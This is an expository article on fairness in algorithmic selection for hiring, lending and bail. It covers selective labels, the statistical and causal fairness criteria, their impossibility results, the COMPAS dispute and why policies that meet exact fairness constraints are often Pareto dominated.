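# Learning fair selection policies from past hiring, loan and bail decisions

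## What is a selection policy, and when does it treat groups fairly?

A selection policy is a rule that maps what a decision-maker knows about a person to a decision to select or reject them, or to a probability of selecting them. Employers apply such rules to job applicants, lenders to credit applicants, and courts to defendants awaiting trial. An organisation that has made many of these decisions can train a new rule on its own records, using statistical methods that link people's characteristics to later outcomes. The new rule may select members of one race or sex more often, or more accurately, than members of another, which raises the question of fairness. Researchers have proposed several mathematical definitions of equal treatment between groups, but no policy can satisfy all of them at once except in special cases.

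### Three decisions and the records they leave

Suppose an employer has more applicants than posts. For each applicant, the firm has a résumé and perhaps a test result and interview notes. Managers hire some applicants and rate each hire's performance a year later. A satisfactory rating counts as a good outcome. The firm never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

A lender's records have the same gap. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls working as a graduate student for a company that wanted to use machine learning to improve its microlending decisions. Loan officers approved or refused each application, and the company recorded who repaid. If a trial algorithm would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower defaulted. This was not possible when the algorithm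 would have approved an application that an officer had refused, because the applicant never received a loan.

In a bail case, a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. The court's records include the charge, the defendant's age and criminal history, and the decision. Release counts as selection, and a good outcome means the defendant returns to court and commits no offence in the meantime. A defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing, so nobody observes whether the judge was right to detain them.

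The same notation applies to all three cases. X is what the records contain about a person, and A is the person's group, defined by a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law or ethics restricts differential treatment. S is the past decision, with S=1 if the person was selected, and D is the new policy's decision. Y is the outcome the person has, or would have had, if selected, with Y=1 if that outcome is good. A person with Y=1 is called *qualified*, whether or not a past decision-maker selected them.

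Everybody has a value of Y, but the records contain it only for people with S=1. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues named this condition *selective labels* in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. It also occurs outside hiring, lending and bail. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) give the example of child welfare agencies, whose risk tools are trained only on the cases that caseworkers chose to screen in. Speaking of a rejected applicant's Y requires assuming, as D'Amour spells out, that a person's outcome depends on the decision that person received, but not on who or what made it or on decisions about other people. This assumption fails if, for example, a loan turns out differently when loan officers approve it and call the borrower to encourage payment than when an algorithm approves it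 and nobody calls.

How much we can learn about rejected people from selected ones depends on how past decision-makers chose. The *propensity* is the probability that they would select a person with given recorded characteristics, P(S=1 | X=x). Suppose a lender approved 30% of applicants with a certain income and credit history. If nothing else about those applicants affected both approval and repayment, the repayment record of the 30% is a reasonable guide to what the other 70% would have done. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (Jia, Hanasusanto and colleagues, 2023) bases its method for hiring, loan and bail decisions on this inference and states the two assumptions it needs.

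*Positivity* means that every kind of person had some chance of selection, so the propensity is above zero for every x. A lender that refused every applicant with a past bankruptcy has no evidence about whether such borrowers would repay. The other assumption is that there is no *unrecorded confounder*, meaning information missing from the records that influenced past selection and also predicts the outcome. Perhaps the officers approved the 30% because those applicants brought a convincing business plan that nobody recorded. The approved applicants would then be better risks than refused applicants with identical records, and their repayment rate would overstate how often the refused applicants would have repaid. An analyst can look for failures of positivity by searching the records for kinds of applicant who were never selected, but the records alone cannot rule out an unrecorded confounder.

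### From a prediction to a policy

A prediction estimates how likely a good outcome is. A selection policy is a rule for deciding whom to select given that estimate, and it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and often on a limit on how many people can be selected. Let r(x) be the probability that a person with characteristics x is qualified. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that the policy with the lowest expected loss selects everyone whose r(x) exceeds some threshold, which depends on how bad it is to select an unqualified person relative to rejecting a qualified one. In its lending example, a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns. Lending is then profitable on average only if r(x) is greater than 6·(1−r(x)), which puts the threshold at 6/7, or about 86%. If a default cost only twice what a repaid loan earns, the lender would use the same predictions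 but set the threshold at about 67%.

Jia and colleagues choose a different objective, *precision*, which is the share of selected people who are qualified, P(Y=1 | D=1). They also set lower and upper limits on how many people the policy may select. Without the lower limit, an employer could come close to perfect precision by hiring only the safest applicant.

D'Amour notes that human decisions produce real outcomes, but nobody can rerun last year's decisions under different conditions. A new algorithm has produced no outcomes, but an analyst can apply it to every old file and see what it would have recommended. If the officers selected someone (S=1), the outcome is in the records whatever the algorithm recommends. If they refused someone the algorithm would select (S=0 and D=1), no outcome exists, and the algorithm's precision can't be calculated without it. Outcomes are also missing for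 people whom both policies reject, and they are needed to work out what share of all qualified people the new policy finds.

Kallus and Zhou define every fairness criterion relative to a population, because a lender can treat groups fairly among its past borrowers but not among its applicants. In the definitions below, the population is all applicants, and we assume for now that Y is known for everyone.

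### Four criteria of equal treatment

Deleting race or sex from the files does not make a policy neutral between groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute this to redundant encodings, meaning that other characteristics predict the deleted one. *Classification* gives the example of web browsing: a visit to one particular site is only faintly associated with being female, but many such visits together identify a person's gender quite accurately. Fairness criteria therefore usually compare a policy's results across groups, and they differ in which results they compare.

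*Demographic parity* asks for equal selection rates. For groups a and b,

P(D=1 | A=a) = P(D=1 | A=b).

Its supporters hold that all groups have an equal claim to jobs or credit. Because it does not involve Y, an employer can also check it without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, and prejudiced performance ratings cannot distort the check. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

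Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Dwork and others, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, an employer can meet the criterion by hiring qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other at the same rate. As *Classification* points out, the unqualified hires will then perform worse, and their group acquires a poor track record. Second, when the groups differ in their share of qualified members, demographic parity rules out even a perfect policy, one that selects all the qualified people and nobody else. The chapter's study of US credit scores, based on 174,047 people, illustrates the first objection. With equal acceptance rates for four racial groups, the share of bad risks who would get credit was more than three times as high in the Black group as in the Asian group.

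*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, compares only qualified people:

P(D=1 | Y=1, A=a) = P(D=1 | Y=1, A=b).

Each side is a *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of qualified people whom the policy selects. When the two rates are equal, someone who would repay a loan has the same chance of getting one in either group. A perfect policy satisfies the criterion, so better data make it easier to meet. The criterion's main weakness is that it depends on Y, the recorded outcome. If managers mark down good work by women, or if police arrest Black suspects for conduct that they overlook in white ones, that injustice becomes part of the definition of who is qualified. *Classification* concedes this but answers that the complaint applies to any learning from such data, with or without a fairness constraint. The chapter suggests that where no adequate outcome measure exists,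 the right course may be not to use a learned rule.

Equal opportunity also leaves open what happens to people who are not qualified. *Equalized odds* closes that gap by adding a second equation, for Y=0:

P(D=1 | Y=y, A=a) = P(D=1 | Y=y, A=b), for y=1 and y=0.

With y=0, each side is a *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of unqualified people whom the policy selects. Equalized odds includes this extra requirement to rule out policies that are accurate for a majority group but little better than guesswork for a minority. Hardt and colleagues describe it as moving the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can respond by collecting better information.

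They also show how to equalize both error rates without retraining a model. Their method starts with a finished yes-or-no rule and sets two probabilities for each of two groups: the chance of selecting a person the rule would accept, and the chance of selecting a person it would reject. A small linear program finds the four values that minimize expected loss while equalizing the error rates. The program needs the frequency of each combination of prediction, group and outcome, which selective labels don't provide. The method also illustrates critics' objection to the criterion. When the groups have different shares of qualified people, the most accurate available score generally has unequal error rates, so a policy that equalizes them decides less accurately for some people than it could. It may do so by drawing lots or by setting a different bar for each group.

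*Equal precision*, also known as predictive parity, turns the condition round and starts from the decision:

P(Y=1 | D=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 | D=1, A=b).

Selection then means the same thing in both groups. If a judge found that defendants rated low-risk missed court far more often in one group than in the other, the judge would have a reason to discount the rating for that group. The main objection is that a policy can meet this standard and still reject most of one group's qualified members, because the formula doesn't count rejected people.

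A related property of scores is *calibration* within groups, which means that among the people in each group whose score is v, a fraction v are qualified. *Classification* observes that ordinary training tends to produce roughly calibrated scores whenever the data reveal group membership, so requiring calibration changes little in current practice. Chouldechova warns that a calibrated score does not guarantee equal precision. If a calibrated score is 0.9 for everyone above the bar in one group and 0.7 for everyone above it in the other, precision is 0.9 in the first group and 0.7 in the second.

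### Why the criteria conflict

Let p be the qualified share of a group. For a yes-or-no policy, p and the two rates determine everything else:

selection rate = TPR·p + FPR·(1−p)

precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1−p))

A policy with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups satisfies equalized odds, so applicants with the same Y have the same chance of selection in either group. Its selection rate and precision can still differ between groups. In a group of 1,000 applicants with p=0.5, it selects 400 of the 500 qualified people and 100 of the 500 others. The selection rate is 0.50 and the precision is 0.8, meaning that 80% of new hires succeed. In a group of 1,000 with p=0.2, it selects 160 of the 200 qualified people and 160 of the 800 others, which gives a selection rate of 0.32 and a precision of 0.5.

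An employer could choose different rates. The table gives some possibilities for the same two groups, with figures for the group with p=0.5 before the slash and for the group with p=0.2 after it.

| What the policy equalizes | TPR | FPR | Selection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.32 | 0.80 / 0.50 |
| Equal opportunity and equal precision | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
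| Equal opportunity and demographic parity | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.425 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.32 |
| Demographic parity and equal precision | 0.32 / 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.80 |

Once p is given, a policy has two rates to set in each group, so after one group's rates are chosen, two equalities determine the other's. Combining equal opportunity with demographic parity means that about two thirds of the people selected from the group with the smaller share of qualified people are unqualified. Combining demographic parity with equal precision means turning away 68% of the qualified people in one group and 20% in the other. All four rows are arithmetically possible, but the records may not contain enough information to achieve them. Selecting 80% of qualified people but only 5% of unqualified people takes much more accurate information than doing so with an FPR of 0.20,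 and an employer without it would have to accept a lower TPR.

Chouldechova put the conflict into a single identity. She coded reoffending as 1, but the identity keeps its form when Y=1 is the good outcome:

FPR = (p / (1−p)) · ((1−precision) / precision) · TPR

If two groups have the same precision and TPR but different p, their FPRs must differ. So when qualified shares differ, a policy generally can't satisfy both equal precision and equalized odds. *Classification* notes an exception for policies with an FPR of zero. Such a policy has a precision of 1 in every group and can satisfy both criteria even if it misses some qualified people, but few employers or judges can select anyone with that much certainty.

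Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. They considered calibration within groups and two balance conditions, which require that qualified people have the same average score in both groups and that unqualified people do too. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same share of qualified people.

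A short argument, which *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) also uses, shows why. Let m₁ be the common average score of qualified people and m₀ that of unqualified people. A group with qualified share p then has an average score of p·m₁ + (1−p)·m₀, and calibration makes this average equal to p. The resulting equation, p = m₀ + p·(m₁−m₀), can hold for two different values of p only if m₀=0 and m₁=1. Every qualified person then has a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. If the groups have equal qualified shares, all three conditions can hold without perfect prediction. For example, a score that assigns p to everybody meets them, even though it doesn't distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones.

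Allowing small violations of the three conditions helps little. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly satisfy all three only when prediction is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal shares of qualified people. Their theorem holds however the score is produced, so it applies to a panel of human assessors as much as to an algorithm.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds when groups have different shares of qualified people. Equalized odds requires the same TPR and FPR in both groups, so their selection rates differ by (TPR−FPR) times the difference in their qualified shares. If the shares are unequal, the selection rates match only when TPR equals FPR, meaning that the policy selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that anyone who insists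 on both criteria when the shares are unequal has to select at random.

### The COMPAS dispute

Test designers encountered such conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s, when they tried to define fair educational and employment tests. The modern debate began in 2016 with COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to US courts. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly for pretrial release. Scores run from 1 to 10, and COMPAS labels 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and compared errors for 7,214 defendants. The table treats a low-risk rating as selection and no new arrest as Y=1, and its percentages are calculated from ProPublica's counts. These figures describe the scores, not how judges used them.

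| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified share (no new arrest) | 49% | 61% |
| Selection rate (rated low risk) | 41% | 65% |
| True positive rate | 55% | 77% |
| False positive rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 65% | 71% |
| New arrest among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed that 45% of Black defendants with no new arrest had a medium or high rating, compared with 23% of white defendants with no new arrest. These shares are one minus the true positive rates. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias and appealed to predictive parity. It applied that criterion to the people rated higher risk, and similar shares of them in both groups went on to a new arrest, as the last row shows. ProPublica answered that the result looks different from the standpoint of defendants, especially those whom the score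 wrongly marked as future criminals.

Both claims are true of the same counts. One concerns how often people with a given rating reoffend, which matters to a judge who sees the rating. The other concerns how likely a person who will not reoffend is to get a bad rating, which matters to that defendant. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 and above, but that its error rates were unequal across the range of cut-offs, including the cut-off of 7 that some critics of ProPublica preferred. She traced the imbalance to the difference in recorded reoffending, which was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. As a rough check from the counts, if COMPAS had rated Black defendants with the same TPR and FPR as white defendants, 70% of the Black defendants with medium or high ratings would have had a new arrest, against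 59% of the white ones, so Northpointe's preferred measure would have differed between the groups.

The identity explains why some gap had to appear, but it doesn't determine the size of the gap or which criterion a court should give up. A more accurate score would have narrowed the differences on both sides. Chouldechova also calculated how unequal errors can affect penalties. Suppose a court gives the maximum penalty to everyone rated above low risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the expected penalty then differs between groups by the range from minimum to maximum times the difference in their chances of being rated above low risk. On ProPublica's counts, the expected penalty is higher for Black defendants in this group by about 21% of the range.

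*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data-processing error that had raised the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's data set from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts qualified shares and precision but has little effect on the true and false positive rates, so ProPublica's main comparison still holds. Chouldechova followed ProPublica's processing, so her 51% and 39% are probably too high as well.

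Arrest is also an imperfect record of crime, and p is not fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule after considering how an algorithm will classify them and what will follow. In the model, an authority first randomizes some decisions so that both groups have the same true and false positive rates. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties until equal shares of both groups comply. Because the qualified shares are now equal, equalized odds and equal precision hold together. However, the same classification may bring a larger fine, or a smaller benefit, to members of one group than to members of the other. The result also depends on Y being something that people choose, such as whether to file a tax return. A job applicant has less control over next year's performance rating.

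Adding criteria to the list also does not settle whether a policy is fair. Smola and Smola proved that if two groups differ at all in the distribution of their recorded characteristics, a policy that passes any finite list of statistical comparisons will still fail some other comparison. Their theorem allows a criterion to test any difference between groups, including differences that few people would call unfair, so it is a stronger argument against certifying policies as fair than against any particular policy. Hardt and colleagues found a limit that is harder to dismiss. They constructed two situations with identical joint statistics for group, score and outcome, but with different causal relationships among them and different intuitions about what is fair. No criterion that uses only those statistics can distinguish the two situations, which is the main argument for criteria that refer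 to causes.

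## What do causal fairness criteria require, and what do they cost?

Causal fairness criteria are defined by what would have happened if something, such as the decision or the person's group, had been different. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) sort them into two families in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. One family compares decisions among people who would fare alike if selected, and in some versions also if rejected. The other compares a person's decision with the one they would have received as a member of another group. The researchers also prove that, with most of these criteria, a policy that satisfies the criterion is almost always worse to a broad class of decision-makers than some policy that violates it.

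### A hiring example

An employer is hiring for a skilled trade. Every applicant takes a test, and the employer sees only the applicant's group A and test score T. It does not see E, the training opportunities the applicant had when young, or M, the applicant's skill. A causal diagram draws an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects:

A → E → M → Y

E → T and M → T

A → D and T → D

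Group membership affects opportunities, for example through segregated schools. Opportunities build skill, which determines how well a person would perform if hired and also raises the test score. Opportunities also raise the score through coaching, which teaches test technique that is useless on the job. The arrow from A to D allows for a policy that uses group membership directly. Nilforoshan and colleagues use a diagram of this shape for college admissions.

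Suppose the average score is 60 in group a and 52 in group b, and that belonging to group b lowers every member's score by exactly 8 points. Five of those points reflect lower skill and three reflect less coaching.

### Comparing people with the same potential outcomes

*Counterfactual equalized odds* is equalized odds with Y defined as the outcome each applicant would have if hired, regardless of the recorded outcome.

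Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) proposed the criterion in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* because past decisions often change the recorded outcomes. In their example, teachers want to predict which pupils will fail an exam without help. Everyone who gets tutoring passes, but only boys attend because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice. A model that correctly identifies every pupil who would fail without tutoring seems to raise false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flagged were tutored and passed. Lowering the boys' predicted risk to remove these apparent errors would take tutoring away from boys who need it.

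Coston and colleagues tested a standard correction, which equalizes error rates on recorded outcomes, on 100,000 simulated people. The treatment in the simulation worked equally well in two groups, but 71% of one group received it, compared with 40% of the other. Before the correction, the risk score had equal error rates in both groups when judged against outcomes without treatment. Among people who would have had a bad outcome without treatment, the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.50 in both groups. The correction lowered it to 0.42 in the group treated more often and 0.36 in the other, so it underrated risk more in the group that was already getting less help. Coston and colleagues prove that equal error rates on recorded outcomes carry over to outcomes without treatment only if several terms cancel, and they find no general reason to expect that.

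The same mistake can make predictions less accurate. Coston and colleagues used more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to compare a model trained on all recorded outcomes with one trained to predict what would happen without an investigation. If half of all calls were investigated, the first model would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended with a child placed outside the home, compared with 27% for the second.

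*Counterfactual predictive parity*, in the form that Nilforoshan and colleagues study, concerns the people whom a policy rejects:

P(Y=1 | D=0, A=a) = P(Y=1 | D=0, A=b).

Among the applicants the employer rejects, the share of good workers must be the same in each group. Coston and colleagues also define a version for selected people, which amounts to equal precision across groups.

*Principal fairness* also takes account of what happens to people after a rejection. Let Y₀ be the outcome a person would have if rejected. Job performance at the firm has no such value, so suppose the outcome is whether the applicant has steady work in the trade two years later, at any firm. Some applicants would succeed whether or not this employer hired them, some only if it did, some in neither case, and a few only if it rejected them, perhaps because they would then find a job that suited them better. Imai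 and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, require equal selection rates within each of these four types:

P(D=1 | Y=y, Y₀=y₀, A=a) = P(D=1 | Y=y, Y₀=y₀, A=b), for every y and y₀.

Their reasoning is that a decision-maker should not discriminate between people whom the decision would affect in the same way. Their numerical example comes from bail, where selection means release and each group has 500 defendants:

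| Type of defendant | Release rate, both groups | Number in group a | Number in group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offends whether released or detained | 20% | 150 | 100 |
| Offends only if released | 50% | 140 | 160 |
| Offends only if detained | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| Never offends | 80% | 150 | 200 |

The judge satisfies principal fairness but not counterfactual equalized odds. The judge releases 34% of the defendants in group a who would offend if released, and 38% of those in group b. The rates differ because more of these defendants in group a would offend even in jail, and the judge releases that type least often. If nobody could offend in jail, the two criteria would be the same. Which criterion fits a case better therefore depends on whether the consequences of rejection differ from person to person.

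### Changing the applicant's group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, start from the applicant's group instead of the decision. Let D(b) be the decision that a member of group a would have received as a member of group b, with everything that group affects changing too. *Counterfactual fairness* requires

P(D(b)=1 | X=x, A=a) = P(D=1 | X=x, A=a),

and the same with the groups exchanged.

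Suppose an applicant from group b scored 62. The auditor calculates the counterfactual score in three steps. The auditor first infers what is particular to this applicant, here a score 10 points above the group's average, then changes the applicant's group to a, and finally works out the resulting score, which is 70. A counterfactually fair employer must treat a 62 from group b like a 70 from group a, which it can do by setting the cutoff at 68 for group a and 60 for group b. A single cutoff of 65 would not be counterfactually fair, because it rejects this applicant at 62 and would have accepted the same person at 70.

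A policy may have to use group membership to be fair. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour and ignores race therefore overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, adding race to the calculation removes the overcharge.

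The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only variables that group does not affect. The hiring example has no such variables, and many real problems have few. Kusner and colleagues studied 21,790 law students and assumed that race and sex affect both college grades and admission test scores. They therefore predicted first-year law grades from an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, or from the parts of the college grades and test scores that race and sex did not explain. This made the predictions slightly less accurate.

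In the hiring example, counterfactual fairness requires the employer to compensate group b for all 8 points, including the 5 that reflect skill. The employer will then hire some members of group b who are likely to perform worse than members of group a whom it rejects. Kusner and colleagues accept this. They argue that if a person is less likely to repay a loan because prejudiced employers would not hire them, the lender should not base its decision on that difference.

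*Path-specific fairness* lets the employer choose which influences to remove. It might regard the effect of group through skill as legitimate, and object only to the effect through coaching and to direct use of group. Let Π be the set of objectionable paths and D_Π the decision a person would receive if their group changed only along those paths. The criterion is

E[D_Π | W] = E[D | W],

where W is some or all of the recorded information. If W is all of it and Π contains every path from A to D, this is counterfactual fairness. In the example, changing the group along the two objectionable paths turns a 62 into a 65, so the bar for group b should be 3 points lower instead of 8. The diagram cannot tell the employer which paths are objectionable. That is a moral judgement, and here it is worth five points.

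Critics argue that fairness sometimes requires treating a person differently in the two imagined worlds. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) argues that an algorithm can be fair without satisfying counterfactual fairness. Coston and colleagues describe a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers supported her less than they would have supported a boy. If she had been a boy, she would not have needed a tutor, so a school that treats her as if she had always been a boy will not give her one.

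The two families can also contradict each other. In an example from Imai and Jiang, a recorded characteristic, measured from 0 to 1, has no bearing on anyone's outcome but helps to determine group membership. A policy that selects everyone above 0.4 is counterfactually fair, because changing a person's group would not change the characteristic. But it violates principal fairness, because it selects 84% of one group and 36% of the other although the groups have identical potential outcomes. Cut-offs of 0.8 for the first group and 0.4 for the second would select 36% of each and satisfy principal fairness, but they violate counterfactual fairness, since many people would get a different decision in the other group. Kusner and colleagues address cases like this by protecting any characteristic that causes group membership as well as the membership itself.

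### Is race a cause?

Counterfactual fairness assumes that "if this applicant had belonged to another race" has a definite meaning, which many statisticians doubt. Holland's 1986 maxim, "no causation without manipulation", limits causes to things that someone could in principle change. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) explains that this excludes race and gender because nobody can assign them to a person.

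Greiner and Rubin replied in 2011 by proposing to study the effect of perceived race instead of race. An experimenter can put different names on identical résumés and see whether employers respond differently. This is a sound test of the arrow from A to D, but not of the rest of the diagram, because a new name on a résumé does not change where the applicant went to school. Researchers can therefore use perceived race to study direct discrimination, but not the 8-point gap in test scores that counterfactual fairness was meant to address.

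Others object that perception leaves out most of what race is. Sen and Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a composite of many features, some of which can change. Researchers can then experiment on single features, but *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) points out that this leaves it unclear how to interpret a counterfactual about race as a whole. Kusner and colleagues had suggested adding the parents' race to the diagram, but the same difficulty then applies to the parents' race.

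Kusner and colleagues defend treating race as a cause. They read a change of race as shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which may be feasible even if nobody could make all of them at once. They also consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex are causes, because the claim that unfairness is real depends on causal chains that start with race and sex. This defence works if the auditor lists the specific changes. Two auditors with different lists may reach different verdicts on the same policy, and the definition provides no basis for choosing between the lists.

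The dispute does not arise for the first family of criteria. Imai and Jiang argue that principal fairness has an advantage because it requires changing only the decision, which employers and judges control.

### What an auditor has to know

Every causal criterion involves quantities that the records lack. The table lists them with the assumptions that would let an auditor estimate them.

| Criterion | What the records lack | What the auditor must assume |
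|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalized odds and predictive parity | Y for people rejected in the past | Positivity and no unrecorded confounder |
| Principal fairness | Y for rejected people and Y₀ for selected people | The same for both outcomes, and that the decision never helps some people while harming others |
| Counterfactual fairness | What each person's file would contain in another group | A causal diagram and usually its equations |
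| Path-specific fairness | The same, for changes along the chosen paths | The same, and a choice of paths |

The extra assumption for principal fairness rules out one of the four types, which in bail is defendants who would offend only if detained. Imai and Jiang show that the auditor can then work out how common the other three types are in each group from the offending rates under release and under detention. The assumption fails in their own table, where 100 of the 1,000 defendants offend only if detained. Employers have a more basic problem because they rarely learn anything about the people they reject, whereas courts can record offences in jail and run experiments. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) proposes measuring the largest gap between groups within each type, separately for judges who see a risk score and judges who do not.

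Criteria based on what would happen if a person's group were different need stronger assumptions. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable could not confirm the equations behind a causal diagram, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. Recent methods still depend on such equations. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) constructs sets of likely outcomes that stay the same when a person's group changes. Its proof assumes that a person's group and file together determine all the background factors that shaped the file, and that these factors are independent of group. The hiring example was built that way, since group and score determine exactly how far each applicant is from the average. Even if the background factors are independent of group among all applicants, they may not be among past hires.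 If managers demanded more of group b, the members of group b they hired will have unusually favourable background factors.

The diagram is also uncertain. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible diagrams, according to *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method resamples the data many times, uses a search algorithm to find diagrams that fit each sample and the auditor's background knowledge, and repeats the fairness audit for every diagram.

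The researchers tested the method on 1,000 simulated people, each with a group and two other features. The result depended on the auditor's assumptions. When the method was told only that group comes before the other features, it estimated that changing people's group would turn 58% of one classifier's negative predictions into positive ones, with an interval from 50% to 67%. With no background knowledge, the estimate was 21%, with an interval from zero to 60%. When the researchers ruled out an arrow from group to the first feature, the estimate fell to 0.4%. An auditor who was wrong about that arrow would have declared an unfair classifier fair, or the reverse.

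Valério and colleagues also trained classifiers on ProPublica's COMPAS data without using race. Assuming that race, age and sex come before criminal history, they found that among white defendants whom one classifier predicted would not reoffend, 29% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been Black. The interval around that figure was too narrow to show at three decimal places, but it covers only uncertainty about the arrows in the causal graph. The method also assumes no hidden variables. The search algorithm assumes data without selection bias, and records of hiring, lending and bail decisions are seldom free of it.

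*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) takes another approach, combining variables into clusters and learning only the arrows between clusters. It uses a less demanding criterion, interventional fairness, which compares the average decision if everyone belonged to one group with the average if everyone belonged to another. Kusner and colleagues had rejected this kind of criterion because a policy can satisfy it while discriminating strongly against half of the people and strongly in favour of the other half.

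### Why almost every fair policy is dominated

Suppose the employer knows everything in the table, so checking is no longer a problem. Nilforoshan and colleagues ask what is then lost by meeting each criterion.

The paper considers decision-makers who value good outcomes and may also value diversity. Hiring an applicant with characteristics x is worth r(x), the probability that the applicant is qualified, plus a bonus λ if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group. One manager may set λ at zero and another at a high value. The paper calls such preferences *consistent*, meaning that all the decision-makers agree on whether an applicant is worth hiring at all and on how to rank applicants within a group, but may disagree about how to weigh one group against the other. A cap limits the share of applicants the policy can select.

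If a policy hires someone from group b with r=0.5 and rejects someone from the same group with r=0.7, swapping the two raises expected performance without changing the number of hires from each group. Every decision-maker in this class therefore prefers the swap. An efficient policy leaves no such swaps, so it must set one cutoff for r in each group, selecting everyone above it and rejecting everyone below it.

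With two groups, an employer using an efficient policy has only two numbers to choose, the score cutoff for each group. The cap on hires determines one of them, because every hire has some value and an efficient policy therefore fills all the places. Requiring equal true positive rates determines the other. Counterfactual equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, but the employer has nothing left to adjust. In the earlier table of possible policies, an employer could choose a group's true and false positive rates separately, but a single cutoff on a given score determines both.

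The last equation could hold by coincidence, but moving a few unqualified applicants from one side of a bar to the other would then break it. The phrase "almost every" distribution in the theorem excludes such coincidences. With finitely many kinds of applicant, a distribution is a list of probabilities, and a list drawn at random from a smooth density has no chance of producing the coincidence. The paper extends the idea to continuous characteristics, provided applicants' values do not concentrate at single points.

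So for almost every distribution, a policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning that some other policy within the cap is better according to every decision-maker in the class. Similar arguments cover path-specific fairness and principal fairness, which imposes even more equations. The reasoning does not depend on the criterion being causal, and the paper proves an analogous result for ordinary equalized odds. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) find in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that fairness definitions more broadly "typically" lead to strongly dominated policies.

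The theorem does not quantify the loss, and it applies only to exact equality. An employer that tolerates a one-percentage-point gap between error rates may find an efficient policy that meets this looser standard.

Counterfactual predictive parity is less restrictive. It adds only one equation to the cap, so two bars, one for each group, can satisfy both, and an efficient policy may exist. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that none exists in a common case where the chances of success follow beta distributions and the underrepresented group has the lower average. If everyone faced the same bar on r, a smaller share of the rejected applicants would be qualified in that group than in the other. To equalize the shares, the employer has to raise the bar for the underrepresented group and reject better applicants from it, which reduces both diversity and the number of good hires.

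### The admissions simulation and the lottery

To illustrate the theorem, Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants, a third of them from a target group with fewer educational opportunities. The college sees race and a test score and can admit half of the applicants. Opportunities average 0 in the target group and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Preparation M equals opportunities E plus random variation, and the score is

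T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E·M + random variation,

which gives average scores of 51 and 60. Better preparation makes graduation more likely, and so does admission. The college values each expected graduate at 1 and each member of the target group at an extra ¼.

The researchers calculated the best policy under each causal criterion and compared it with the efficient policies, which they found by varying the two groups' admission cutoffs. For every criterion, some efficient policy produced both more graduates and more students from the target group than the best policy meeting that criterion. Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was to admit every applicant with probability one half, regardless of race or test score. The same policy was best under path-specific fairness when the researchers counted only the path from race through opportunities to the test score as unfair.

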